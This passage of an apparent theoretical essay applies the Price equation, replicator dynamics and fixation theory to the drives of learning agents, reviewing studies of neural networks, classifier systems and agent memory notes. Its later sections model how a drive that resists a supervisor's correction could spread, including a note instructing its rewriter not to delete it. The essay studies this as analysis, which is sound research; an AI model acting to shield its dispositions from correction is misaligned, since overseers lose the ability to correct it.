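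The law does not require a population, because its quantities can come from another source. The update of the mean depends only on M, f, b and the noise, so two populations with different shares but the same values of these quantities have the same change in mean. As the variants cluster more tightly around their mean, the slope f becomes an ordinary gradient. Their variance shrinks towards zero, so M has to be something else, such as a step size. The result is an update to a single list of numbers, which is how most neural networks learn.

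In a biological population, M is the variation that actually exists, so selection cannot change a trait that is the same in every organism. In gradient descent, the network's designer supplies M, so the network can move in a direction that no existing variant represents. A learner can therefore follow Frank's law without containing competing drives or any other variants for selection to act on.

Noisy training is a partial exception. Networks usually learn from small random batches of data, which makes their updates noisy. Frank argues that when this noise outweighs the gradient, the positions a network visits over time act like a population. But these are successive states of one network and do not compete for control at the same moment.

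Frank also extends the grouped form to learning. The look-ahead optimizer takes several fast steps from a stored set of weights, then moves the stored weights partway towards the result. He treats the fast steps as change within a group and the blending as selection between groups, although there is only one trajectory of weights. He acknowledges that the law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and says its value lies in the connections it makes between fields.

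### Reinforcement as a covariance

Borgstede and Eggert's 2021 multilevel model of behavioural selection applies an extended Price equation to learning within an individual's lifetime. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information* explains that earlier models of this kind relied on a formal analogy between learning and natural selection. Borgstede and Eggert instead connect the two through evolutionary fitness. They treat a reinforcer, such as food, as a statistical predictor of fitness in a given context. An animal that finds more food tends to leave more offspring, so behaviour that brings food is associated with higher expected fitness.

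The 2021 model assumed that all individuals are alike, but in real data they never are. Borgstede (2024), in *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, divides the population into uniform classes and weights each individual's fitness by the reproductive value of its class, which is how much its members are expected to contribute to future generations.

The workshop robot has no offspring, so its reward has no link to reproductive fitness. Its behaviour still covaries with reward, but the model's explanation of why that reward should matter does not apply here.

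Covariances also appear in the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In actor-critic learning, one part of the learner estimates values and another chooses actions. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* says that the tendency to choose an action changes with the covariance between reward and eligibility, which measures how much that tendency contributed to the choice. The paper notes a similarity to the Price equation but calls the processes "fundamentally different".

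The softmax learner from the previous section shows why the difference matters. Let care have a share x and speed the rest. The eligibility of care's score is 1 − x when care acts and −x when speed acts, which averages to zero. Its covariance with payoff is

x(1 − x)r_care − (1 − x)x r_speed = x(1 − x)Δ

where Δ is care's advantage in payoff. This is exactly the rate at which care's score rises. Yet the softmax learner does not follow the replicator equation. A covariance in a learning rule is therefore not enough to make its drives behave like replicators.

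### What the equation explains

The Price equation holds for any "before" and "after" because it only rearranges the definition of a mean. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs this answer. In his view, the equation defines selection in general, which no model with particular assumptions can do.

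His best example is the long dispute over whether to explain altruism in animals by benefits to relatives who share the altruist's genes or by benefits to the group. The Price equation shows that the two explanations split the same covariance in different ways.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, accepts that the Price equation is always true, but shows that many similar equations are equally true and can attribute the same change to different effects.

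In the worked example, selection added 0.05, which is the variance of resistance, 0.1525, times the slope of the best straight line through growth, about 0.33. The points do not lie on a line, so growth does not rise by a constant 0.33 per unit of resistance. Going from a resistance of 0 to 0.5 adds 0.1 to growth, and going from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.25. The curve 0.9 + 0.05z + 0.3z², where z is resistance, fits all three drives exactly. The version of the equation built on this curve also gives a selection term of 0.05, but the coefficient on z is 0.05 instead of 0.33.

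As Gardner would point out, the equation does not assume a straight line, and the slope times the variance always gives the correct total. But reading the slope as the effect of resistance on growth is misleading, because the slope depends on the current mix of drives. It would be close to 0.2 if speed and care held nearly all the control, and close to 0.5 if care and curiosity did. Price had a similar worry. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

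Van Veelen tests this on simulated data, giving 27,500 parents gene scores from 0 to 1 and making their expected number of offspring rise with the square of the score, with no linear effect. The straight-line version of the equation still holds exactly, but it gives a linear effect of 0.984. He recommends choosing between versions by ordinary statistics, and suggests that the coefficients of the right version should stay constant when the composition of the population changes. Three drives would be too few to choose between the versions, because a quadratic curve can pass through any three points.

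Chance causes a further problem. In an example from van Veelen (2024), *The Generalized Price Equation*, one parent carries a gene and has two offspring, while the other lacks it and has none. The Price equation holds exactly and gives a slope of 2, but two parents are far too few to show what the gene does. Similarly, the robot's care drive might grow only because it happened to get an easy batch of jobs. Gardner addresses this by defining growth as an expectation over possible outcomes, which removes luck from the selection term, but that expectation must then be estimated by other means.

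The Price equation also does not predict the next update. In the worked example, selection would add about 0.044 next time instead of 0.05 if each drive's growth factor stayed the same, but that assumption is not part of the equation. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* concedes that the equation does not estimate unknown quantities or make forecasts, but holds that critics who dismiss it for this reason miss the point. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, go further and propose it as the core of a general theory of evolution. Van Veelen's version does not make forecasts either, as *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on his work, notes.

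Forecasting with the Price equation requires a model that supplies w and Δz, such as the replicator-mutator equation. In the discrete-time form of that model, wᵢ is fᵢ/φ, and Δzᵢ is Σⱼ Qᵢⱼzⱼ − zᵢ, the average resistance of whatever drive i turns into minus the resistance of drive i itself. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that the Price equation's terms correspond to causes only if one adds substantive assumptions about what causes what.

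So the Price equation is useful for tracking changes in an agent's drives, but its fit to a learner is no evidence that the learner's dispositions evolve. For example, plain gradient descent on two weights that sum to one violates the replicator equation. Suppose it moves 0.01 of control to the better drive at every update. If the better drive starts with a share of 0.1, its share is multiplied by 1.1 and the other's by about 0.99. At equal shares, the factors are 1.02 and 0.98. The Price equation fits both updates exactly, as it would if a programmer had typed in the new shares.

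A replicator model can fail this test. With fixed payoffs, it requires the ratio between the two drives' growth to stay the same as their shares change, but here the ratio is 1.11 in the first case and 1.04 in the second. Passing the test would show only that a learner's shares follow the rule, not that its dispositions are distinct and lasting enough to count as a population.

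## Do dispositions in a trained network form a Darwinian population?

A learner's shares can follow the replicator equation even if nothing inside it evolves, so it matters what counts as an evolving population. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, summarised Darwin's argument in three principles:

- The members of a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Members that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
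- Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same.

Lewontin's three criteria mention neither genes nor organisms. *Grades of Organization and the Units of Selection Controversy* explains that he proposed them as jointly sufficient and then argued that selection can act at several levels of organisation at once. The criteria therefore don't rule out drives inside a learner.

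The principle about heritable fitness requires a drive's success, as well as its aim, to carry over from one update to the next. Suppose the workshop's orders switch at random between fragile parts and rush jobs, and the two are equally common and equally well rewarded. The robot's care drive keeps its aim between updates, but its success at one update does not predict its success at the next, so its share has no lasting trend.

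*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls Lewontin's summary of these conditions perhaps the most commonly cited one, and offers two new versions because such a summary can play two different roles. Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree. In a paradigm Darwinian population, inheritance is reliable, variation is plentiful, and differences in reproduction come from the members' own traits rather than accidents such as location. Bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic are a clear example. A marginal population only partly meets the basic requirements of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction.

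Placing a trained network on this scale requires knowing what its units are, whether anything copies them, whether later units resemble earlier ones, and whether a unit's success comes from its own traits.

### Gradient descent as selection among random changes

Natural selection keeps or discards random changes, while gradient descent calculates which change would help. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the two agree on average when the changes are small. Their procedure trains a single network by trial and error:

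1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. Compare the loss (a measure of the network's error) before and after.
3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the change with probability exp(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

A network with one weight shows why this works. Suppose the loss rises by 2 for each unit of weight, β is 1, and each random change is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The procedure always keeps a change of −0.1 because it lowers the loss. A change of +0.1 raises the loss by 0.2, so the procedure keeps it about 82 percent of the time. The average move is half of −0.1 plus half of 0.082, or about −0.009. The weight therefore moves downhill on average, although the procedure never calculates a slope.

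In the limit of very small changes, the average movement is

dw/dt = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss

where σ² is the variance of the random changes. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. In the example, it gives −0.01, close to the −0.009 above. If the procedure keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, the average direction stays the same, but the speed no longer depends on how steep the loss is. In simulations, the match also held approximately for changes of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

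The result is about averages over many training runs. In the example, a single step is ten times as long as the average progress per step, so one run wanders widely. Ordinary gradient descent also never produces the variants that the trial-and-error procedure rejects.

The main difficulty in applying Whitelam and colleagues' proof to drives is that selection acts on the whole network. At each step the current network competes with one altered version of itself, and they point out that "a population of individuals is not required". The proof therefore supports the idea that training selects among successive networks, but it doesn't bear on whether the dispositions inside a network compete with one another.

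### Competing circles in a small network

Studies of modular addition come closer, because researchers can say exactly what the competing parts are. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. A network can solve this by placing the numbers around a circle, so that adding a number means rotating by its angle. With 59 numbers, there are 29 circles that work, and they differ in how far apart successive numbers sit.

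In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each circle was present in a network's embedding, the list of adjustable values that represents each number. Random starting values contain a faint trace of every circle. After training, all but three to five circles had shrunk almost to nothing.

To find out which circles survive, Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, with different random values elsewhere in the network. Circles that started stronger survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers also changed the starting strength of individual circles by hand. A circle made much stronger than the rest survived nearly every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that starting strength affects survival.

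More circles survived when the embeddings were larger, and fewer survived with weight decay, a rule that constantly shrinks all the weights. Without weight decay, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise. Circles seem to compete because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights that each one needs.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, follow the competition inside a single neuron. Their main network has 512 neurons and works on a clock with 23 hours, which allows 11 frequencies, each corresponding to one circle. Every neuron starts as a mixture of all 11 and ends with one. For each frequency, let α be its strength in the neuron's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D the misalignment between the two. Early in training,

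dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

where p is the number of hours on the clock. Training also reduces D, and a well-aligned frequency grows fastest because cos D is then close to 1.

A head start matters more under these equations than under the replicator equation. If D is zero and α starts at √2 times β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², so the growth rate per unit of strength is proportional to strength. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start at 0.002 and 0.001. By the time the stronger has grown tenfold, to 0.02, the weaker has reached only about 0.0018. The stronger is now 11 times as strong as the weaker, whereas the replicator equation would have kept the ratio at 2.

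He and colleagues prove that one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and derive how long this takes. The proof assumes that all frequencies start equally strong and very small, that the network squares its neurons' inputs, and that it trains on every possible sum. Under these assumptions, the frequency with the smallest starting misalignment dominates. In their experiments, the frequencies started at different random strengths, and starting stronger also helped a frequency dominate.

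These results support an evolutionary reading in some ways. The units are distinct and vary, and a frequency keeps its identity as it grows. They also have something like heritable fitness. Ding and colleagues found that circles that grew faster in the first few training steps were more likely to survive, and that starting strength and early growth together separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy.

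The word "fittest" is misleading. Ding and colleagues count a circle's starting strength as a measure of its fitness, but in a replicator model starting strength corresponds to a drive's starting share. A species with a thousand founders is more likely to survive than one with ten, though its members need not be better adapted. Circles of different frequencies are mathematically equivalent, so one can survive without being better at the task. A circle's early growth is closer to what biologists mean by fitness.

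The early stage also involves little competition in the ecological sense, because no frequency affects any other in the equations above. In each neuron, the 11 frequencies grow side by side, and one gets so far ahead that the rest hardly matter. Each neuron ends with one frequency, but all 11 survive somewhere among the 512 neurons.

### Where ecological equations fail

If circles or features interact like species, ecological equations should describe them. The best known are the Lotka-Volterra equations, in which each population grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate that the other populations raise or lower.

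Ding and colleagues fitted a general version of these equations to the strengths of their circles. It matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but errors quickly built up when they used it to reconstruct a whole training run. The equations had too many adjustable coefficients. With 29 circles, each circle's equation has 435 terms that multiply two strengths together. A simpler equation without these terms worked better:

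dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the strength of circle i, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of circle j on it. The model reproduced the training runs well even when the fitting method set most of the coefficients to zero.

I don't think the success of a linear equation by itself counts against the evolutionary view. If each type in a population grows at its own fixed rate, the amount of each type follows a linear equation, and its share of the total follows the replicator equation with fixed payoffs. Adding positive effects of one type on another gives the replicator-mutator equation, as if some of type j turned into type i.

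The other terms allow changes that cannot happen under the replicator equation. If aᵢⱼ is negative, circle j reduces circle i by an amount that does not depend on how much of circle i there is. If bᵢ is positive, a circle can grow from nothing. The fitted coefficients showed some pairs of circles competing and others cooperating. When Ding and colleagues started a network with two strong circles and set all the others to one millionth, training sometimes revived one of the tiny circles instead of keeping the second strong one. This also suggests that the replicator equation does not fit, since under it the tiny circle would have had to grow enormously faster than its rival.

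This evidence has limits too. As Ding and colleagues note, theory already predicts roughly linear dynamics for very wide networks, so a good linear fit is not surprising. They also studied only one task.

Cooperation between circles is easier to fit into the replicator equation, which allows a circle's value to depend on which others are present. Ding and colleagues found this dependence when they removed circles from a network. With one circle left, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

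In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) tested ecological models on networks that learn tasks one after another. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. For each of the 20 ordered pairs, they trained a network on the first task and then on the second. They treated the first task as a resident species and the second as an invader, and measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on the first task, which averaged about 28 percentage points.

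Ecological models did not predict individual features well. Lotka-Volterra equations with fixed coefficients beat the simpler baselines in 0 of 60 tests, even though one baseline just gives each feature a constant growth rate. Dipu and colleagues also fitted the equations to short stretches of training, in case the coefficients changed over time, but none of the 330 stretches had stable coefficients. The fixed coefficients were estimated from the network's derivatives, which may partly explain the failure. Still, the short-stretch results suggest that any fixed set of coefficients would fit poorly.

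A score at the level of whole tasks did much better. Before training on the second task, Dipu and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features. The score is

ρ = 1 − √(e / e₀)

where e is the classifier's error on the second task and e₀ its error when the labels are scrambled. A score of zero means that the existing features are no help, and a higher score means that they already suit the new task. Higher scores went with less forgetting, with a correlation of −0.79. For three pairs, forgetting stayed below 20 points, and these were the three pairs with the highest scores.

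The 20 pairs come from only five tasks, so they overlap heavily. In a test that reassigned the task labels in all 120 possible ways, eight arrangements gave a correlation at least as strong, for a p-value of 0.067. A separate run gave a p-value of 0.033. In a harder setting, where the network had to choose among the classes of all the tasks, the correlation fell to −0.20, which is not statistically significant. On larger tasks, whose scores were nearly all the same, it ranged from −0.38 to 0.05. Dipu and colleagues expected it to weaken there, because a score that barely varies cannot predict much.

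Even where the score works, it is little evidence that dispositions form a Darwinian population. It measures how well old features suit a new task, without reference to reproduction, inheritance or shares of control. One can predict how badly learning something new will disrupt a network without treating the network's parts as organisms.

The study's replay experiment, which mixed stored examples of the first task into training on the second, bears more directly on drives. In all 20 task pairs, 325 or fewer stored images brought forgetting below a tenth of the original accuracy, and the median pair needed 100. That is at most about 3 percent of the first task's 10,000 training images. A small amount of continued reinforcement may therefore preserve an old disposition that new training would otherwise displace. The compatibility score did not predict how many images a pair needed. The first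 few images helped most where forgetting was worst, partly because there was more to recover.

### Rules and notes that are copied

The network studies show growth and decline but no copying, which one very broad theory of evolution treats as essential. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) describes evolution as a form of learning in which a loss function takes the place of fitness. The theory is largely speculative and possibly extends to the history of the universe. It holds that natural selection in the full sense begins only when the slowest-changing variables become digital and start to replicate. Before that, there is only selection for stability and persistence. By this standard, changes in a network's weights during training are learning but not yet Darwinian evolution.

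Learning classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in the 1970s, do contain copying. Each system controls its behaviour with a population of if-then rules. For the workshop robot, one rule might be "if a part is made of glass, slow down". Rules gain or lose fitness as the system acts and receives rewards. Occasionally, a genetic algorithm copies some of the fitter rules, changes a few symbols in the copies, and deletes other rules to make room.

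The parts of the model are all easy to identify here. The units are rules, a rule's share can be the fraction of the population made up of its copies, and the programmer sets the mutation rate. A rule's success depends largely on its content, but also on which other rules are present, and some rules can spread even when they worsen the system's performance. The definition of fitness varies between versions. In XCS, a widely used version from the 1990s, fitness depends on how accurately a rule predicts reward, so a rule that reliably predicts a poor reward can be fit.

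Current AI agents that keep a persistent memory have something similar. Many agents built on language models write notes to themselves, read them in later sessions, and revise them. Suppose the workshop robot works this way and a language model rewrites its notes every night. One note reads "Carry glass parts slowly because they crack". On average, 10 percent of the notes about care disappear each night, and 30 percent lead to a second note that applies the same idea to another kind of part. Each note about care therefore becomes 1.2 notes, the growth factor from the first section. Suppose also that one rewritten note in 20 keeps "slowly" but loses the reason, and a later rewrite turns it into advice about speed. One could measure this revision rate by reading the files.

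The notes do not copy themselves, but that does not rule out evolution, since viruses evolve even though they rely on cells to copy them. The language model that rewrites the notes acts more like a breeder than a cell, because its judgement helps determine which notes last. A note's wording can influence that judgement, for example if it includes an instruction not to delete the note.

The number of notes is only a rough measure of control, because the robot may read one note before every job and another once a month. A note's share of control is better measured by how often it changes what the robot does. An agent may also keep one copy of each note and edit it in place, in which case the notes persist without reproducing.

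Several of the values that models stated in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* survived repeated changes, which is some evidence that written values persist. What a model writes is the right thing to measure when studying whether notes are inherited. Evidence that some notes spread because they work better is harder to find, since most studies leave out the step where an agent selects one update over another.

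### The verdict, condition by condition

Variation is the easiest condition for a trained network to meet, if one can identify the units. Circles and frequencies are distinct and differ from the start of training. But none of the network studies above identifies anything as broad as a drive. The closest case is the Gemma experiment from the section on learning rules, where the experimenters had trained both personas into the model.

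Inheritance holds in a weak form. A frequency in a neuron resembles itself at the next update, and frequencies that do well early tend to do well later. But this is persistence, as when a tree resembles itself a year later. It is enough for the replicator equation, which requires only that a share carry over from one step to the next.

Dispositions in a trained network are not copied, and this matters most when learning revises drives. In the first section, care kept 70 percent of control despite a 5 percent revision rate, but that calculation assumes many separate copies of the care drive. About a twentieth of them change at each update, while reinforcement increases the rest. If the robot has a single care drive that changes all at once, the drive has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 updates unrevised and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 100. Once it has changed, reinforcement has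 no care drive left to increase.

A disposition that exists in many separate parts falls between these cases. In He and colleagues' network, an average of about 46 neurons share each frequency, so losing one neuron would not remove the frequency. Each neuron arrived at its frequency separately rather than by copying another, but together they provide the numbers that the calculation needs. If a drive likewise consists of separate habits for different kinds of job, and learning revises these one at a time, the replicator-mutator equation may describe it fairly well.

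Differences in success depend only partly on a unit's own traits. A circle's starting strength and alignment are its own traits, but they come from random initial weights and have little to do with how useful the circle is. Its survival also depends on weight decay, the size of the network and the other circles. The success of drives under reinforcement probably depends more on their traits, because reward depends on what a drive makes the agent do.

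A trained network is therefore a marginal Darwinian population at best. Classifier systems come much closer to the paradigm case, and an agent's memory can as well if the agent copies its notes and keeps the more useful ones. Results about average shares can carry over to a network whose learning rule has the right form. Results that depend on a lasting balance between reinforcement and revision also require the network's drives to exist in many parts.

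## When a self-protecting drive spreads

If the workshop robot's care drive consists of many separate habits, reinforcement can balance revision, and a model with two types is enough to find that balance. We can then add a version of care that resists revision to find when self-protection is an advantage.

### The balance share

The two types are a favoured drive, here care, and a background that contains every other drive. The model has three quantities:

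- x is care's share of control.
- σ ("sigma") is care's advantage, which is its growth factor divided by that of the background.
- u is care's revision rate, which applies to each of its habits separately.

A revised habit joins the background and never returns. Each update has three steps:

1. Reinforcement multiplies care's share by σ and leaves the background as it was. The total becomes σx + (1 − x), or 1 + (σ − 1)x, which is also the average growth.
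2. Revision moves a fraction u of care into the background, which leaves σ(1 − u)x.
3. Dividing by the total makes the shares sum to one again.

new x = σ(1 − u)x / (1 + (σ − 1)x)

Care's share stops changing when the total equals σ(1 − u). Solving for x gives the balance share:

x = (σ(1 − u) − 1) / (σ − 1)

With σ at 1.5 and u at 0.1, care settles at 70 percent of control. If it starts at 1 percent, it reaches about 60 percent after 20 updates and 69 percent after 30.

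*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) analyzes a similar model of two genotypes, in which a genotype's replacement rate is its growth multiplied by its unmutated fraction. Care's replacement rate is σ(1 − u), or 1.35, and the background's is 1, because a background drive that changes its aim stays in the background. Care keeps a lasting share as long as its replacement rate is above 1, and it disappears if faster revision pushes the rate below 1. At equilibrium, the population's average growth is also 1.35, so a new drive has to grow faster than that to spread.

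### The invasion condition

Now let a few of the care habits steer the robot away from correction, like the protected variant in the first section. Protection removes a fraction θ ("theta") of the revision rate and costs a fraction c of growth. The variant therefore grows by σ(1 − c) and changes its aim at the rate (1 − θ)u. While it is rare, the average growth stays at σ(1 − u), so each update multiplies the variant's share by

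λ = (1 − c)(1 − (1 − θ)u) / (1 − u)

The advantage σ has cancelled out. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, describes this kind of quantity as invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare variant in a population that has already settled. The variant invades if λ is above 1, which means that

(1 − c)(1 − (1 − θ)u) > 1 − u

With full protection, θ = 1 and the condition becomes c < u. If a drive loses a tenth of its habits to revision at each update, a variant that prevents all of this loss spreads as long as protection reduces its growth by less than a tenth. The limit is lower for partial protection. At the same revision rate, a variant that prevents 80 percent of its revision spreads only if protection reduces its growth by less than about 8 percent.

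Suppose a self-protecting variant of a drive has 5 percent lower fitness than the ordinary version but is revised only one fifth as often. If the ordinary version is revised at a rate of 10 percent per update, the variant's growth factor is 0.95 × 0.98, or 0.931, against 0.9 for the ordinary version. The variant gains about 3.4 percent per update on the ordinary version, eventually displaces it, and settles at a share of 0.93. If the revision rate is 5 percent, the variant dies out, because its factor is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, against 0.95 for the ordinary version. A supervisor who doubles the rate of correction from 5 to 10 percent can therefore cause a protective trait that was dying out to spread.

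A protected drive can displace an ordinary drive that has a different aim and earns more reward. Suppose the supervisor's corrections change 30 percent of care's habits at each update but none of curiosity's. Care has an advantage of 1.5 over the background and curiosity has 1.2. Care's replacement rate is 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05, which is below curiosity's 1.2, so curiosity displaces it. If corrections changed 10 percent of care's habits, care's replacement rate would be 1.35 and curiosity would disappear. The two rates are equal when corrections change 20 percent of care's habits.

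| Drive | Growth relative to background | Revision rate | Replacement rate | Balance share against the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| Care with 80 percent protection | 1.425 | 0.02 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| Care with full protection | 1.425 | 0 | 1.425 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary care under heavier correction | 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Curiosity with full protection | 1.2 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

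A drive that grows more slowly than the background dies out even if it is fully protected. Protection can at most prevent all revision, which makes the replacement rate equal to the drive's growth. A fully protected drive with a growth of 0.95 therefore has a replacement rate below 1. While it is rare, it loses half of its share about every 14 updates, compared with every four or five if a tenth of its habits were also revised at each update.

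The invasion condition can also be insufficient when the favoured drive is barely better than the background, because a variant has to outgrow the background as well as the ordinary version of its own drive. With σ at 1.05, u at 0.1 and full protection at a cost of 0.08, the cost is below the revision rate, but the variant's replacement rate is only 0.966. The variant outgrows ordinary care, but both decline relative to the background.

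Protection helps the whole agent in this model. When the 80 percent variant takes over, average growth rises from 1.35 to 1.40, because every revision in the model is a loss. Studying whether a drive might block useful correction would require a model in which some revisions are improvements.

### The part played by chance

The invasion condition describes average growth, but a new variant may begin as a single habit, and sampling noise can remove it before reinforcement has much effect. *Structural Drift*, which applies population genetics to sequential learning, describes how noise acts on a type that selection neither favours nor disfavours. Its share does not change on average, but random changes eventually carry it to 0 or 1.

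Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the probability that a new gene takes over. He used organisms that carry two copies of each gene, and noted that his general formula also covers those that carry one. For a single copy of such a gene, the probability is

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the variant's proportional gain per update, λ − 1, and N is the effective sample, which measures how noisy each update is. For a neutral variant (s = 0), the formula reduces to 1/N.

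Take full protection at a cost of 0.05, with a revision rate of 0.1 and an effective sample of 100. Then λ is 0.95/0.9, so s is about 0.056, and the variant has a probability of about 0.10 of taking over, against 0.01 for a neutral variant. Protection raises the odds tenfold, yet nine such variants in ten still disappear. (Kimura's formula assumes two competing types, and here the background holds a further 30 percent of control. Since the background leaves no lasting descendants in care, a neutral variant really competes with about 70 care habits and has a probability nearer 0.014.)

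If protection did not reduce fitness, the probability would be about 0.20. James and Jain reach the same figure by another route in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* (2016), which studies a variant with a very low mutation rate in a large population whose members mutate often. If each harmful mutation does severe damage, the variant's chance of taking over is about 2U, where U is the harmful mutation rate. If each does only mild damage d, the chance is about √(2dU/π). With U at 0.1 and d at 0.01, the chance is about 0.20 under severe damage and 0.025 under mild damage. Protection therefore helps a drive much less when revision wears it down gradually than when a single revision ruins it.

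Smaller effective samples weaken selection between protection with a net benefit and protection with a net loss. With an effective sample of 10, the 5 percent variant takes over with a probability of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a neutral one. Full protection with a 12 percent penalty, which outweighs its benefit at this revision rate, still takes over with a probability of 0.08. With an effective sample of 100, that probability falls to about 0.0005.

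A few failed experiments are therefore weak evidence that a drive cannot spread. *Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* examines variants that raise the mutation rate, which tend to go extinct in experiments when they start out rare. In its simulations, a single copy of such a variant had about 1 chance in 1,800 of taking over, even though selection favoured the variant, and this chance per copy was the same however many copies the population began with. Similarly, if five training runs each began with one protected habit, all five would lose it more than half the time. If each run began with ten protected habits, about two runs in three would end in a takeover.

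Experiments on organisms give the theory mixed support. In a long-running experiment on *E. coli*, variants that roughly halved an unusually high mutation rate took over in two lineages. James and Jain point out that the takeover was slower where the reduction was smaller, as their theory predicts. The slower takeover took 1.8 times as long, which is within the range of 1.2 to 4.5 times that they calculate under different assumptions. In a yeast experiment, however, the time to take over seems to increase with the mutation rate, which contradicts the theory.

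### What the effective sample means in a learner

In biology, the effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which shares would change by chance as fast as they do in the real one. A learner's effective sample is the number of independent draws that would produce as much random change in shares as one update does.

If the robot keeps written notes and copies some of them each night, the effective sample is close to the number of notes it copies. *From Bad to Good*, a study of simulated populations, similarly uses the average number of individuals that produce offspring in each generation, and treats it as an upper bound. If a robot has 1,000 notes and copies only 100 of them, its effective sample is about 100 at most.

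Other learners copy nothing, but one can still work out their effective sample from the size of the random changes. In the idealised population, the variance of a share x after one update is x(1 − x)/N. Under Cross's rule, two drives that earn the same payoff r have a variance of ε²r²x(1 − x), where ε is the step size. Setting these equal gives

N = 1/(εr)²

A step size of 0.1 and a payoff of 1 give an effective sample size N of 100. Halving the step size quadruples N and halves s, the growth advantage that a difference in payoff produces, so Ns doubles. Slow learners therefore follow selection more closely than fast ones.

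The effective sample may also change during training, for instance when batches vary in size. According to Otto and Whitlock, earlier work found that the relevant size for a fluctuating population is the harmonic mean, which gives small values more weight. If the effective sample alternates between 50 and 200, the learner behaves as if the sample were always 80, not the ordinary average of 125.

The balance share depends on the effective sample size. Bull and colleagues explain that a finite population behaves much like an infinite one when the population size times the mutation rate is well above 1. With an effective sample of 100 and a revision rate of 0.1, the product is 10, so a balance near 70 percent is a reasonable description. When the product is far below 1, as it is for a drive that exists as a single unit, one type makes up nearly the whole population until another replaces it.

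### How long a takeover lasts

Without sampling noise, the fully protected variant would take about 170 updates to go from 1 percent to 99 percent of the care drive. But *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* (2019) points out that formulas without noise are inaccurate near shares of 0 and 1. Most variants that survive increased early by chance, and the last few ordinary habits tend to vanish by chance. With an effective sample of 100, Kimura's model gives about 100 updates for the protected variants that take over and about 200 for a neutral variant that does.

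The takeover time grows slowly with sample size. *Sweeps in time* approximates it with a formula that becomes 2 ln(Ns)/s for types that occur singly. Raising the effective sample from ten thousand to a million increases this estimate from about 230 updates to about 390.

A successful variant may take far longer to appear than to take over. If a new protected habit appears once in 1,000 updates, and about one in ten succeeds, the average wait is about 9,500 updates. McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, review models that, as in this example, multiply the rate of new variants by their chance of taking over. These models assume that variants are rare enough for each to vanish or take over before the next appears. That assumption would fail here if protected habits appeared every 20 updates. Pontz, Stana and Ram (2023), in *Fixation probability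 and fixation time under strong recurrent mutation*, develop a version for frequent variants, in which several independent copies of the same variant spread together.

### When growth is not constant

A variant that avoids supervision may do well on familiar jobs and badly on new ones, so its advantage may change from update to update. Kimura considered a gene whose advantage varies at random. In a very large population, a gene that has become reasonably common is almost certain to take over if the variance of its advantage is less than twice the average. Above that limit, it may disappear even though selection favours it on average. In his example, a gene that starts at 1 percent and has an average advantage one tenth of the variance takes over with a probability of only about 3 percent. For the fully protected care variant, whose average advantage is 0.056, the limit is a standard deviation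 of about 0.33 per update, which is large enough that modest fluctuations should not undo the result.

A lasting change in what earns reward matters more. Van Cleve describes a model in which two environments alternate every 50 generations, each favouring a different type. No rival mutation rate can then displace a rate of about 1 in 50, provided that organisms inherit the trait and its mutation rate together. A self-protecting drive meets this condition because the protection is part of the drive. If the workshop switched between fragile parts and rush orders every 50 updates, a drive that changed its aim about 2 percent of the time could outlast one that never changed. But Van Cleve's model lets types mutate in both directions, which the two-type model rules out.

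### When revised drives return or improve

Protection is less valuable when background habits can turn back into care habits. If a background habit has a 10 percent chance per update of becoming an ordinary care habit, care's balance share rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and average growth rises from 1.35 to 1.38. A fully protected care habit then spreads only if protection reduces its growth by less than about 8 percent, instead of 10. If the chance of return is only 1 percent, care's balance share is 0.71, and the model without return is nearly right.

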